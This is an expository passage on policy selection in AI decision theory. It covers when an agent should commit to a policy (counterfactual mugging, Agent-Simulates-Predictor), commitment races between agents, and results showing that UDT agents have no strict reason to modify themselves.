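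E<sub>k</sub>[U | A = a and Y = y] × P<sub>n</sub>(Y = y).

The early inductor supplies the link between the action and the forecast, and the later one supplies the facts about Y. This works only if the early inductor treats Y as independent of the action. If the agent two-boxes when Y is true, the early inductor learns to predict this and no longer treats the two as independent. The post constructs a replacement for Y that is independent of the action. Its author later added that the article has major flaws, because the theorem and examples need a different definition from the one given, and that the result depends heavily on which information is fed in. Someone also has to set k by hand.

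### Whether there is a right time to choose

Different problems can require an agent to choose its policy at different times. Counterfactual mugging shows this when the agent could calculate the result of the coin toss. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the agent knows the result, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2, or $45, on average. Once it knows that the coin landed heads, it can only lose $10 by paying.

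Suppose the agent needs 10<sup>4</sup> steps to calculate the coin. To get the $45, it must choose its policy before then. In the worked example, it had to wait until it understood the predictor, which happened between 10<sup>3</sup> and 10<sup>5</sup> steps. If that took 5 × 10<sup>4</sup> steps, no single time would suit both problems. A slower-growing f would let the agent pay when the coin is easier to calculate, but Demski warns that it would also have to take crazier possibilities seriously.

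Richard Ngo suggested adding another level. The agent would run the inductor for f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use its state after f(n) steps, and then use that to decide how to act after n steps. Suppose f(n) is the square root of n. If n is 10<sup>16</sup>, f(n) is 10<sup>8</sup>, which is too late in the example, but f(f(n)) is 10<sup>4</sup>, which might be early enough. If n is 10<sup>10</sup>, f(n) is 10<sup>5</sup>, which is a good time to choose, but the extra level would give control to a very immature inductor that has run for only about 316 steps.

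The reply to Ngo granted that more levels protect better against harmful information but make the earliest selector's decisions sillier. It argued that no general method can escape this trade-off, because a state can be too early to include information the agent should have used, or late enough to include information it should have ignored. To tell the two kinds of information apart in advance, the agent would have to know what it wanted to learn, which takes either a lot of thought or a lucky starting point.

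This argument rules out a stopping time that works in every world, but a rule could still do well in the worlds an agent is likely to encounter. The reply recommended studying which rules work in practice and which starting beliefs humans have. Another comment proposed respecting human intuitions about what to ignore. Ignoring too much could give control of an AI to beings we don't think exist, while ignoring too little could lose the AI the cooperation of distant agents that reason as it does.

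One reader asked whether the agent could look for counterfactual muggings and ASP problems at the beginning, and decide as soon as it found one. The reply was that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to detect such problems sensibly. Information also doesn't divide neatly into what to use and what to ignore. In the example with Y, the agent does best by using the answer half the time, and a policy can specify that.

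### Racing to commit

Choosing early can also give one agent power over another. In the number-writing game from *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the human who writes 9 and leaves the agent $1 has something like a first-mover advantage.

Suppose two policy-selecting agents play the game. Agent A chooses after 10<sup>4</sup> steps and agent B after 10<sup>6</sup>, and B can simulate A's choice. If A understands the game well enough to expect this, it commits to 9, and B's best response is to write 1. B would have gained by choosing before A, but then A would have wanted to choose even earlier. If both commit to 9 without seeing the other's choice, the numbers add up to more than 10 and both get nothing. An agent that keeps moving its choice earlier will eventually commit before it has understood the rules.

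But B can take away A's advantage by adopting a policy of always writing 5, if A can foresee this after 10<sup>4</sup> steps. If A can't, it writes 9 and neither gets anything. Whether an agent should race therefore depends on what the other agent can foresee, as in ASP. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* conjectures that the outcome of such games changes greatly when the two agents use different f, but doesn't analyze this.

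For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski suggests a policy of cooperating with a probability slightly above the agent's estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. If both players start at 50% and each adds 2 percentage points to what it last saw from the other, they reach full cooperation after 25 rounds. This isn't an equilibrium, because an opponent gains by cooperating slightly less than the policy does. Demski thinks play might still stay close to it.

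The same worry led researchers to set asymptotic decision theory aside for a while. They believed that two agents using it would crash into each other in Chicken. Appel traced this belief to a confusion between an agent that considers one embedder and an agent that considers three. If the agent always went straight against its copy, it would keep crashing, and the embedder in which the other driver swerves would fail the reality filter. One of the theory's inventors proposed another embedder that passes the filter and under which the agent should still never swerve. Appel and the inventor agreed that the original paper excludes this embedder, because it requires that two agents that always take the same action get the same payoff in an embedder. The outcome therefore depends on whether the theory keeps this requirement.

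### Keeping an early policy

An agent that decided after 10<sup>5</sup> steps to one-box will eventually learn that the box is full. It could then gain another $1,000 by dropping the policy and taking both boxes. But if the agent were going to do this, and the predictor could foresee it, the box would be empty. Policy selection avoids the problem by preventing the agent from changing its policy later.

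*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that an agent might also have little reason to replace its policy. If another policy that ran about as fast would do better, the current one could copy what the inductor predicts that policy would do. Demski thought that someone could probably prove such a result, but it would not show how an agent could keep thinking about its policy without losing what the early choice gained. He doubted that policy selection would lead to such an agent.

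Demski and colleagues prove a simpler result for UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy by its expected payoff under the agent's starting beliefs. They assume that the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Under this assumption, for every policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy produces the same behaviour and payoff without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

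The proof is short because a single computation chooses everything. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying for the same reason, since a real agent has to do new computation when it meets a new situation. They want results that respect what they call the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

UDT 1.0, an earlier version, comes closer to this because it chooses an action separately for each observation while remaining uncertain about its other choices. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability g, it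 expects $10g from pressing green and $5(1 − g) from pressing red. It therefore presses red whenever g is less than one third, and would then gain by turning itself into UDT 1.1.

To show that UDT 1.0 also has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues rule out such traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it makes the agent trust itself without reasoning about how it decides. They then look for narrower assumptions, for example that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation.

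ASP breaks the assumption about outward behaviour that both theorems share. An agent that takes 10<sup>8</sup> steps to settle on one-boxing may get nothing, because the predictor can't follow that much computation. If the agent rewrote itself as a simple one-boxer after 10<sup>5</sup> steps, it would take the same action and get $1,000,000. The theorems also take the agent's starting beliefs as given, and the hard part of policy selection is choosing which early state of the inductor to take them from.
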